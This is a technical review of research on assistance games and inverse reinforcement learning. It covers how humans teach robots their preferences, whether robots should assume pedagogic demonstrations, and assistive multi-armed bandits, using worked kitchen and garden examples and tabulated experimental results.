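The office supplies example does depend on the difference between Alice's options and the robot's. Alice makes two items whether or not she mixes them, while the robot makes 100 items if it mixes them and only 90 if it doesn't. When she values the two kinds of item almost equally, mixing is the better choice for the robot but a very slightly worse one for her. If the robot could make 100 of a single item, its options would be the same as hers, multiplied by fifty. At $\theta = 0.49$, making two staples would then lead to a total reward of $102 \times 0.51 = 52.02$, which is more than the 51 from mixing, and Alice would have no incentive to teach at any $\theta$.

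A larger difference has the opposite effect. If the robot could make only 70 of a single item, Alice would do best to make one of each for any $\theta$ between 0.29 and 0.71, and teaching would add about 3.1 to an average of 54. So the gain of 0.27 depends on the robot being able to make 90 of a single item.

A person may still have a reason to teach a robot that has the same abilities as she does. Suppose Alice and the robot can each make coffee, tea or cocoa on the same equipment. Her favourite drink is worth 10 to her, her second choice 8 and her third 0, and the robot considers all six possible rankings equally likely. Today she makes a drink while the robot watches. Tomorrow the robot will make one for her, but both know that the coffee will have run out by then.

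She likes coffee best and tea second. As an expert she makes coffee today and earns 10. The robot learns that coffee is her favourite, which is useless tomorrow, and has to guess between tea and cocoa. On average its guess is worth 4, for a total of 14. If she makes tea today instead, she gives up 2, the robot concludes that tea is her favourite, and tomorrow it makes tea. The total is 16. (The robot's conclusion is false, and it would lead to the wrong drink once the coffee was back.)

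Alice has a reason to teach because the robot will face a choice that her best behaviour leaves open. This can happen when their abilities differ or when the kitchen changes. The same ambiguity made it impossible to identify the reward behind her morning coffee until the beans ran out, but now Alice can reduce it by teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim only that games with this property exist, and the reviewer's question doesn't undermine that claim.

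### When teaching costs nothing

Alice gave up 0.02 in reward to teach the robot in the office supplies example. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which she could teach it without losing any reward. The two players again have the same abilities, and they are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and Alice and then the robot will each add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

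An expert working alone who wanted the first shape would have to put her block at the side. If she wanted the second shape she could begin with either position, so she would choose the side half the time. A robot that assumes an expert therefore treats a block at the side as twice as likely under the first shape. If $b$ is its prior probability for the first shape, the new probability is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

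With $b = 0.2$ this comes to 1/3, so the robot still guesses the second shape and puts its own block on top. Assuming Alice is more careful doesn't help, because the formula already describes an expert who never makes a mistake. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half.

If Alice wants the first shape, this is worse for her than anything in the office-supply example. If she puts her block at the side, the robot puts its block on top. If she puts hers on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape and puts its block at the side. As long as the robot takes her for an expert, they build the second shape whatever she does.

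The remedy extends the chain of best responses in Theorem 3 by one step. The robot responds to an expert, Alice responds to that robot, and then the robot responds to that Alice. When $b$ is below 1/3, both of Alice's moves lead to the same result, so she has no reason to prefer either. The method therefore has her assume that the robot occasionally makes a mistake. If she wants the first shape, she places the block at the side, which makes the robot less sure of the second shape and so more likely to build the first by mistake. If she wants the second shape, she places the block on top, which makes the robot certain of it. Her move now shows which shape she wants, and a robot that knows this builds the right one from any prior that doesn't rule either shape out.

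Neither signal reduces the person's reward, since someone who wants the second shape can just as well begin at the top. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning reaches an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal ends up with its own signals that don't reduce reward. When signals do reduce reward, as in the office-supply example, one round may not be enough.

### Instructive routes across a grid

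In the office-supply example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could find Alice's best response by comparing three totals. On a larger problem, an exact search would have to track the state of the world, Alice's $\theta$ and the robot's belief. They therefore devised an approximate rule for the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it was for Abbeel and Ng's drivers.

Drivers with the same feature totals earned the same reward. Combined with Theorem 2, this means that a robot that assumes expert demonstration should match the totals it observed during the lesson. Alice can exploit this. She works out $\phi_\theta$, the totals that the robot would expect from someone with her $\theta$, and then demonstrates the route $\tau$ that maximises

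$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second penalizes her for showing totals that differ from $\phi_\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much she cares about teaching. Ideally the penalty would be the robot's regret, but that takes a lot of computation, so the rule uses the squared distance between the totals instead.

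In an invented example, the rule leads Alice away from the expert route. A map has two good places, A, worth 1 per step, and B, worth 0.8 per step, and Alice has ten steps. An expert walks to A in two steps and stays there for the other eight, earning 8. The robot, however, predicts that a person with Alice's $\theta$ would spend an average of 4 steps at A and 3 at B. A route with 4 steps at A, 2 at B and 4 spent walking earns only 5.6, but it is much closer to that average.

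| Route | Steps at A and B | Reward | Squared distance from (4, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | 8 and 0 | 8 | 25 | $8 - 25\eta$ |
| Both places | 4 and 2 | 5.6 | 1 | $5.6 - \eta$ |

For any $\eta$ above 0.1, she visits both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation on a grid. The robot starts in the middle of the map. The human steers it by remote control for the first half of the time steps, and it steers itself for the second half. The features are smooth bumps whose centres both players know, and the weights $\theta$ are drawn at random between −1 and 1. The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of a route grows exponentially with its reward. The researchers compared a simulated human who maximises reward during the lesson with one who follows the instructive rule. They used the same 500 sets of weights for both,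 first with 3 features and then, on a separate draw, with 10.

They used three measures, all of which are better when lower:

- Regret compares the robot's policy with the best policy for the true weights.
- KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, compares the routes that the robot's estimate predicts with those that the true weights predict.
- Squared distance compares the estimated weights with the true ones directly.

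| | Regret | KL divergence | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 features, instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 features, expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 features, instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. A more instructive route passes through both areas, and the robot then estimates the rewards much more accurately.

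With 10 features, the instructive route barely improves the robot's estimate of the weights (13.3 against 15.3), yet regret falls by almost three quarters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this particularly interesting, and it fits Abbeel and Ng's finding that a robot can perform well by an expert's reward without recovering it. The gap in regret between the demonstrators is about the same with 10 features (11.8) as with 3 (11.1), and on the other two measures the gap is smaller with 10. This makes it hard to accept Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' other comment, that the gap is especially large with 10 features because an instructive route has more to convey.

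The regret in the table also covers only the robot's policy. It leaves out the reward that the human gave up by making detours, although in the theory she has to weigh that loss. The loss would be negligible over a long deployment, but here the demonstration lasted as long as the deployment.

The experiment bears on the reviewer's question about abilities because the human steers the same robot that later steers itself. Both have the same body and the same moves, yet the expert's demonstration is still a much worse lesson.

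### One route or several

A third reviewer asked whether the expert had also demonstrated only one route, and whether this alone might explain the results. Both simulated humans did demonstrate only one. On the invented map, the suspicion looks reasonable, because the instructive rule chooses a single route to match the average that the robot expects over many. If Alice could demonstrate ten times and were as variable as the robot assumes, some of her routes would lead to B even if she did not intend to teach.

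But the simulated expert behaves the same way every time. It maximises reward, so from the middle of the map it would walk to A ten times in a row. Likewise, with $\theta$ at 0.49, the expert in the office-supply example makes two staples every time, and the robot learns nothing from the tenth pair that it didn't learn from the first. So more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have closed the gap. Part of the gap may also exist because the robot modelled the demonstrator as noisy, while the expert was perfect. The experiment didn't include a third simulated human as noisy as the robot's model assumed, which would have shown how much this matters.

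Changing the starting point can make a demonstration more informative. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example on a grid of six cells, some white and one grey, where every step loses reward and the grey cell is worse than the white ones. From one starting point, the best route shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equal. From the top right corner, the best route goes around the grey cell, and this one demonstration rules out every reward that the complete policy would rule out. Both routes are optimal from where they start, so the teacher gives up no reward in either. In the 2016 experiment, every lesson started in the middle, so the human could teach only by her choice of route.

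Cakmak and Lopes had already proposed in 2012 that a teacher choose the starting points and an expert demonstrate from them. Their method adds demonstrations as long as they shrink the volume of the set of reward weights that the learner still considers possible. Brown and Niekum point out that it can stop too soon. If the expert shows two equally good actions in the same state, the remaining weights must lie on a flat surface, which has no volume even though it may contain many different rewards. They instead look for the smallest set of demonstrations that rules out every reward the full policy would rule out.

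A teacher can also adapt to the learner during the lesson. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) had a simulated teacher choose each demonstration based on the learner's current policy. They designed one version for a teacher who knows exactly how the learner updates, and another for a teacher who knows very little about it. In a driving simulator, the learner progressed much faster than with an uninformative teacher. Teaching can therefore help even when the learner sees more than one demonstration.

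All these teachers were programs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that designers should expect experienced human users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, even at the expense of reward. They add that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software faults, and cite the investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in a series of accidents. Theorem 3 shows that a user can have a reason to depart from expert behaviour, but not that she will notice it or know what to do instead. There is some evidence that people do adjust. Ho and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) that people perform a task differently when they are teaching it.

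Still, the simulated human on the grid knew which algorithm the robot used and could calculate the feature totals it would expect. Osa and colleagues suspect that in more complicated robotic tasks, people may find it easier to give a nearly optimal demonstration than an optimal lesson. To teach the robot as well as possible, Alice would have to think about how it learns while she makes the coffee.

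## Whether people teach, and whether a robot should assume it

A cook preparing chicken for her own dinner washes her hands to keep the raw meat from contaminating anything else. If she is teaching a beginner, she may also make sure he sees her do it. *Showing versus Doing* uses an example like this to introduce two experiments on whether people demonstrate a task differently when someone will learn from them. Theorem 3 shows only that they can have a reason to do so.

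The researchers first worked out what a good teacher would do. They began with the noisy expert described earlier, who is merely doing the task, and an observer who uses Bayes' theorem to infer her reward from her route. A teacher then chooses a route $j$ with probability

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

She is more likely to take a route the more strongly it would lead the observer to the true reward $R$, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly she keeps to the routes that teach best. Similarly, 2, 18 and 202 are better examples for teaching the concept of an even number than 2, 2 and 2. A random draw is equally likely to produce either set, but a learner who sees only twos will probably think "even number" means the number 2.

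### Detours over safe colours

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some were only doing the task. Others earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner who would see their moves could identify the right goal. To reach a goal above and to the right, a person could go right first or up first, but going right first was ambiguous because another goal was at the lower right. For two of the goals, people showing the goal to a partner took the clearer route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, a difference the model had not predicted.

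The second experiment comes closer to teaching a reward function. The grid had white tiles, which were always safe, a yellow goal worth 10 points, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these three colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Another 60 people took part, and the researchers excluded two because of missing data. After some practice, everyone learned which colours were safe and earned two cents per point. The researchers told the showing group that another person would watch their moves and then use what he had learned on a different grid, and that his points would be added to their bonus.

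People just doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average per person | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
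| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The researchers then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. The algorithm did not account for teaching, so a literal robot can benefit from a teacher too.

These results are good evidence that people teach when asked to, but they leave two gaps. First, extra steps over safe tiles lost no points, and the two groups earned about the same on their own grids, so the experiment doesn't show whether people will give up reward to teach, as Alice does in the office-supply example. Second, the learner was another person. Ho, Cushman and colleagues write that this kind of demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, which lets a pause or a repetition carry special meaning. The people on the grid could expect a human learner to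 have that understanding, but Alice has less reason to expect it of her robot when she holds the cupboard open.

### A robot that expects to be taught

If people do teach, a robot might learn more by expecting it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues built this expectation into a CIRL game in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). They call the human pedagogic and the robot pragmatic, a term from linguistics for a listener who considers why a speaker chose particular words. In this report, such a robot is called pedagogic.

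The optimal pair of policies in the 2016 paper requires a perfectly rational human who has coordinated with the robot beforehand. Fisac and colleagues drop both requirements. Their human makes mistakes, and the two players work out what her actions mean from the structure of the task. She sees the robot's action $a^R$ before choosing her own, and she chooses with probability

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,\, b,\, a^H,\, a^R;\, \theta)}$$

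This is the noisy expert's formula, except that the value $Q$ now also depends on $b$, the robot's belief about $\theta$. An action can therefore be valuable to her because of what it will teach the robot. As before, $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses.

The robot uses the same formula to interpret what she does:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The robot then takes the action with the highest expected $Q$ under its belief. But $Q$ is the current reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which depends on the new belief $b'$, so the circular problem of the 2016 game returns. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the person's policy and the robot's interpretation of it agree, and compute it backwards from the last step of the game.

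They tested this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. A salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. A soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, but no spinach. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In one game the human wants soup, but the robot at first thinks she wants salad. She makes the same moves whether the robot is literal or pragmatic, and on her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and fails to work out what she wants. The pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make this clear, so it concludes that she wants soup and makes it.

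With four recipes and a robot that initially thinks them equally likely, the chance of cooking the right one was as follows.

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2.5$ | $\beta = 5$ | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human, literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At $\beta = 5$ the success rate more than doubles. The second pair does about as well with a fairly error-prone human ($\beta = 2.5$) as the first pair does with a perfect one.

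All these humans were simulated, though, and those in the second row follow exactly the rule that the robot assumes. Fisac and colleagues say their results show that value alignment is possible "not just in theory, but also in practice", which is a strong conclusion to draw from simulations alone. The table also changes both players at once, so it doesn't show how a literal robot would do with a human who teaches, or how a pragmatic robot would do with a human who doesn't. If Alice wants salad but waits on her second turn because the phone has rung, the pragmatic robot will take her waiting as evidence that she wants soup.

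Their method also does not guarantee a single fixed point, so the players could still adopt opposite codes, as Alice and the robot could with the cupboard. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the most salient convention, and they leave modelling this to later research.

### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019) study the missing combinations in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. They ask whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for an ordinary expert or an ordinary expert for a teacher.

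In their example, a robot watches a person walk somewhere and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, everyone keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

The robot starts out thinking that the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If it sees someone on the grass, either kind of robot knows that the grass is allowed. If it sees someone on the pavement, a literal robot raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to 2/3, because half the people who were free to use the grass would have taken the pavement anyway. A pedagogic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A literal robot therefore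 learns less than it could from a person who is teaching, while a pedagogic robot becomes overconfident when the person isn't.

An example with invented payoffs shows how this can affect what the robot does. Alice walks across the garden, and then the robot has to bring her coffee. She wants it to come straight across the grass if that is allowed, so that the coffee is still hot, and to use the pavement otherwise. The right route is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and asking her first subtracts 2. After seeing her use the pavement, the literal robot calculates that asking is worth 8 and taking the pavement only 6.7, so it asks. The pedagogic robot takes the pavement without asking.

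| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Alice | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Pedagogic Alice | 9 | 10 |

The lowest figure comes from mornings when the grass is allowed but Alice happens to take the pavement. The pedagogic robot wrongly concludes that the grass is forbidden, so her coffee arrives cold.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four payoffs come in this order in every game where the human and the robot receive the same payoff. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $R_0$ the literal robot, which is the best response to her. Let $H_1$ be the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and let $R_1$ be the pedagogic robot, which is the best response to $H_1$. If $U(H, R)$ is the payoff that both receive, then:

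- $U(H_1, R_1) \ge U(H_1, R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$.
- $U(H_1, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_0)$, because $H_1$ is at least as good as $H_0$ with the literal robot.
- $U(H_0, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

The list implies that $U(H_1, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_1)$, so a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The payoff $U$ can be the reward the players earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The human can be an imperfect teacher, as long as she does no worse than she would by not teaching. This condition is mild, but a well-meaning person who confuses the robot would fail it.

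The proof is valid, and a designer who wants to protect against the worst case should build the literal robot, since both of its payoffs lie between the pedagogic robot's two. But designers choose only the robot, not whether people teach. If a fraction $p$ of people are pedagogic, the literal robot in the garden earns $8.5 + 0.5p$ on average and the pedagogic robot earns $7.5 + 2.5p$, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice when more than half of people teach. With other payoffs, this threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the example with the blocks, a literal robot could never build the less likely shape, but a robot that expected a teacher could. In the office-supply example, the robot behaved the same way under either assumption. The claim that the literal robot is "more robust" is therefore about the worst case, and which robot does better on average depends on how people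 behave.

### The robot built for teachers meets some

To find out, Milli and Dragan gave both kinds of robot the demonstrations from the coloured grid in *Showing versus Doing*. Each robot had to infer which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The literal robot assumed that the person was a noisy expert. The pedagogic robot assumed that she earned the reward on the grid plus a bonus whenever her move raised the probability that the literal robot assigned to the true reward. This second model came from cognitive science, and earlier work had chosen its parameters to match the demonstrations.

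From most to least accurate, the pairs came out in this order:

1. Literal robot, people asked to show
2. Pedagogic robot, people asked to show
3. Literal robot, people just doing the task
4. Pedagogic robot, people just doing the task

The difference between the first pair and the last was statistically significant, as the theorem suggests it would be. The theorem ranks the first two pairs in the opposite order, but the difference between them was not significant, so the data don't establish that a literal robot is better with teachers. They do show that the pedagogic robot had no measurable advantage with the people it was designed for. When Milli and Dragan replaced these people with simulated teachers who followed the model, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one, as the theorem predicts, so the problem was a mismatch between the model and the people.

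They suspected that some of the people asked to teach were not actually teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach it. In a simulation where only 70% of the teachers followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

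People might also switch between the two at every step. The best single estimate was that those asked to teach made a pedagogic move half the time. Even a mixture with 1% of one kind of move fitted far better than either pure model, presumably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some of the moves people made. If everyone had taught half the time, the pedagogic robot would still have been 97% accurate. But how often people taught varied a lot, and when the simulation included this variation, accuracy again fell to 90%.

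This can't be the whole explanation, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge, because in the simulations a pedagogic robot at 90% is still more accurate than a literal one. People must have also departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one, and nobody knows what those were. Milli and Dragan regard this as the better argument for a literal robot, since a designer can't correct for deviations she doesn't know about. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one task and a few dozen people.

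### A better prediction, a worse inference

The natural fix is to give the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people. Milli and Dragan tried the half-and-half mixture, which predicted the demonstrations much better but did not improve the robot's inferences. They point out that a model can be better at predicting what people do yet worse for inferring what they want.

The proof is a small numerical example, which can be set in the kitchen. Over nine mornings, Alice wants tea three times and coffee six times. On the tea mornings she opens the cupboard twice and pauses in front of it once. On the coffee mornings she pauses twice and walks past four times. Two models both assign a probability of 2/3 to her opening the cupboard on a tea morning and 1/3 to her pausing. For coffee mornings, the first model assigns a probability of 1/3 to pausing, which matches how often she paused, and the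 second assigns 2/3.

The first model makes her behaviour over the nine mornings four times as probable. But the robot needs help only on the three mornings when she pauses, because the other two actions give her away under both models. The first model has her pausing equally often for either drink, so the robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to the truth each time, and the product is 1/8, or 0.125. Under the second model, a pause means coffee with probability 2/3. This is right twice and wrong once, for a product of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.148. So the model that predicts her less well leads to better inferences. (The paper prints this product with one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the comparison.)

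The example depends on the robot starting with even odds, although Alice wants coffee on two mornings out of three. The second model's error compensates for this wrong prior. With the right prior, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128. Even then, of two imperfect models, the one that predicts Alice's behavior less accurately can be better for inferring what she wants. It might assign probability to things she never does and still get the relative odds of tea and coffee right. Accurate models of people are still useful, because a correct model with a correct prior is the best basis for inference when one is available.

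### Codes that say more and fail worse

Hadfield-Menell made a broader version of this argument in his 2021 interview with Filan. He compared two ways a person could tell a robot her goals by moving through a maze. She can solve the maze as well as she can, and the robot can copy her or infer what she was looking for. Or, if how she moves in the practice maze doesn't matter to her, she can ignore the maze and use her moves as a code.

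A sequence of five moves, each left or right, can encode 32 different messages. Suppose Alice uses the moves to write, in binary, how much she values something on a scale from 0 to 31, with left for 0 and right for 1. She can convey things that no sensible route through the maze would reveal, and with more moves she could convey as much as she liked. But if the robot swaps left and right, it reads every value $v$ as $31 - v$ and pursues what she wants least. Even if they agree on the code, a mistake on her first move changes the number by 16.

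Hadfield-Menell said that when the person and the robot use different codes, nothing limits how badly the robot can do. Solving the maze conveys less information, but it relies only on people being able to do roughly what they want, and in theory the size of their mistakes limits the damage. He also said that having to choose a code turns the designer's task of specifying preferences into a "preference specification specification problem".

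Real teaching falls somewhere between these two. When someone in the garden walks on the grass, or someone on the grid loops over the safe colours, a literal robot can learn from it, because the action is evidence about the reward whether or not she means it as a signal. The two kinds of robot differ in what they infer from the actions she doesn't take. The pedagogic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden because she didn't walk on it, and the robot in ChefWorld infers soup because she didn't add spinach. Such inferences are sound only if she would have sent the missing signal had it been true, so they are unreliable when the teacher is inattentive or half-hearted.

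Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, dispute that expecting cooperation makes communication fragile. They study a teacher and a learner who each reason about the other, and they attribute the fragility to stopping this reasoning after a step or two. In the garden example, a literal robot that sees Alice on the pavement assigns a probability of 1/3 to her being allowed on the grass. If Alice teaches by choosing each route in proportion to how well it would inform this robot, she walks on the grass three times out of four when it is allowed. A robot that expects her to teach this way and sees her on the pavement lowers the probability to 1/5. Another round of reasoning lowers it to 1/7, and further rounds bring it closer to zero.

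Wang and colleagues prove that when the two carry this reasoning through to the end, small differences in their starting assumptions lead to only small differences in their final plans. In their simulations, communication was less affected by such differences than when the reasoning stopped after one step. They say the models behind *Showing versus Doing* and Fisac and colleagues' robot stop early, although Fisac and colleagues describe theirs as a fixed point.

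This answers the worry that Alice and the robot might begin with slightly different ideas about what each action suggests. But the theory still assumes that both of them do all the reasoning, and a literal Alice does none. When she takes the pavement, the right probability that the grass is allowed is 1/3, and every further round of reasoning takes the robot further from it. Wang and colleagues also find a version of Hadfield-Menell's trade-off. The more strictly the teacher and learner keep to the single best signal for each meaning, the more they can communicate, but the more they amplify any disagreement between them. In the extreme case, two players who disagree about which signals are best misunderstand each other completely.

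### Finding out how someone teaches

A robot doesn't have to settle the question in advance. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, object to robots that assign a single strategy to every human, and propose that a robot infer how each user teaches and learns. In the garden, a robot could begin with a probability $p$ that Alice is a teacher. When it sees her on the pavement, its probability that the grass is allowed becomes

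$$\frac{1-p}{3-p}$$

which is the literal robot's 1/3 when $p$ is 0 and the pedagogic robot's zero when $p$ is 1. With the payoffs above, it should ask her about the grass if $p$ is below one half, and otherwise take the pavement.

Learning $p$ is harder. Once the robot knows that the grass is allowed, it could watch whether Alice still uses the pavement half the time. But a teacher would also go back to taking whichever path she liked once she saw that the robot had understood. The mixture that Milli and Dragan gave their robot was a step in this direction. It didn't help, but it used the same proportion for everyone, and people's proportions differed widely.

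People may also change how they teach as they get to know a machine. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that some people avoid clicking on things they are curious about because the recommender system would then show them more of the same. He added that he can give robots better information because he has trained many of them and knows what mistakes they are likely to make. These are anecdotes, but they involve people responding to a machine, which the grid experiments don't. In a review for engineers, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) make the same point in general terms and conclude that a designer has to consider how people will interpret the system. They also report that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to put straight into a control system, and they have to reply that there isn't one.

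The case for the assistance game is therefore stronger for letting the human teach than for having the robot assume that she does. People do change their demonstrations to help a learner, so a model in which Alice cannot do this is incomplete. Fisac and colleagues can fairly claim that a robot gains a great deal from expecting to be taught when people teach as the model predicts. But a literal robot also learns more when the human is teaching, even if it doesn't know that she is, and with the people in the grid task it did at least as well as the robot that expected to be taught. Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human instead, by building robots simple enough that people can see how to teach them.

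## What the game kept from single-agent inverse reinforcement learning, and what it changed

Besides whether Alice teaches, an assistance game depends on several other assumptions about her that the designer has to get right. It takes most of these other assumptions from IRL, along with the method of inference. Its changes fit in a short table.

| | IRL with a passive observer | Assistance game |
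|---|---|---|
| What the robot maximises | Left open; often the inferred reward, adopted as its own | The human's reward |
| What a human action is | A deed that happens to be evidence | A deed and also a message |
| When the robot learns | Before it acts | At any time, including while it acts |
| What counts as success | An accurate estimate of the reward | The reward the human actually gets |

The change in the last row is not entirely new, because Abbeel and Ng already judged their drivers by performance rather than by the recovered weights. The change in the third row brings the model closer to ordinary engineering. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that only academics collect their training data, stop, and then run a test. In practice, a deployed model keeps training on new data while its owners adjust it to changes in the world and in their own goals.

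The game kept five assumptions from single-agent inverse reinforcement learning. Alice has a fixed reward and knows it. The robot knows how that reward leads to her behaviour. Its prior gives the true reward some probability. Both players see the whole state of the world, and there is only one Alice. The situation Hadfield-Menell cares about is people trying to convey their goals to advanced AI systems, which he described as a game with "multiple people, non-stationary rewards, partial information up the wazoo". He doesn't claim that any of the five assumptions holds there. Researchers have since dropped each assumption, usually one at a time.

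### A reward that Alice already knows

Hadfield-Menell, when asked how realistic it is that Alice knows a fixed $\theta$ from the start, said it depends on what $\theta$ stands for. If it is what is good for her overall, in a moral philosopher's sense, it may well be constant, but it's hard to say she has observed it, and its connection to her behaviour might be incredibly complicated. It could instead be how she feels today, which her behaviour follows more closely but which isn't constant.

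*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the reward change over time. One player observes a shifting private state, such as a preference, so she still knows what she wants at any given moment. The other player has to act on indirect signals from her. The paper gives efficient algorithms that let the two players learn near-optimal policies without a central coordinator.

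*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, keeps the reward fixed and has the person discover it. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The player has to divide her pulls between finding out which machine pays best and playing the one that looks best so far.

Suppose Alice grew up without hot drinks. Each morning she asks for one, the robot makes that drink or a different one, and she finds out how good it is. The robot sees her requests and knows which drinks it made, but it never directly observes how much she enjoys them. Its designer knows the rule she uses to choose her requests. The benchmark for regret is having the best drink every morning.

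If she already knew her favourite and only slipped now and then, helping her would be easy. The robot could make whatever she had asked for most often, and the total expected regret would stay bounded however many mornings passed. The regret of an ordinary bandit player, who has to learn the payouts, generally grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same robot can fail permanently when Alice is still learning. Suppose tea is always worth 0.5 to her, and she knows this. Coffee is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average, but she doesn't know that. She tries coffee first, and from then on she asks for the drink with the higher average so far. With probability 0.3 the first cup is bad, and the next day she asks for tea. If the robot breaks ties by her latest request, it makes tea, and she learns nothing more about coffee. She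 keeps asking for tea and the robot keeps making it, so she loses an average of 0.2 every morning. Chan and colleagues prove that in a bandit with one known and one unknown option, there is a positive probability that both players choose the known option in the same round and never switch.

Alice would have got stuck on her own too, since someone who always follows the best average never returns to a drink that began this badly. So the proof shows that a robot that assumes she is an expert may fail to rescue her, not that it makes her worse off. A different robot could rescue her by making coffee on days 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, whatever she asked for, and making her most frequent request on all other days. The forced coffees become rare (one day in a hundred by day 10,000), but they never stop. Her average for coffee therefore approaches 0.7, she starts to ask for it, and in time it becomes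 her most frequent request. Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule of this kind works for anyone who most often picks the option with the best average so far.

Their simulations do show the harm mentioned earlier. Each game had 50 rounds and four options, and each option gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. For each of five learning rules, they trained a neural network to assist someone who follows that rule, and they trained another to assist a noisy expert. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

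| How the simulated human learns | Robot with the right model of her | Robot that assumes a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with a few random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

(Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best. The upper-credible-limit rule favours options that might still turn out well. The Gittins index is close to optimal without help, and Chan and colleagues put the small loss from assisting it down to imperfect training.)

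The robot that assumed a noisy expert also drew bad inferences. After the human had made five choices, its estimate of the payouts was worse than its prior for three of the five learning rules. Chan and colleagues call "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer because the standard method assumes that the person it observes has nothing left to learn.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

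Win-stay, lose-shift gained the most from assistance. Someone who follows this strategy asks for the same drink again if she liked the last one, and otherwise asks for a different one at random. On her own she does badly. If coffee is good nine times in ten and tea half the time, in the long run she will still drink tea one morning in six.

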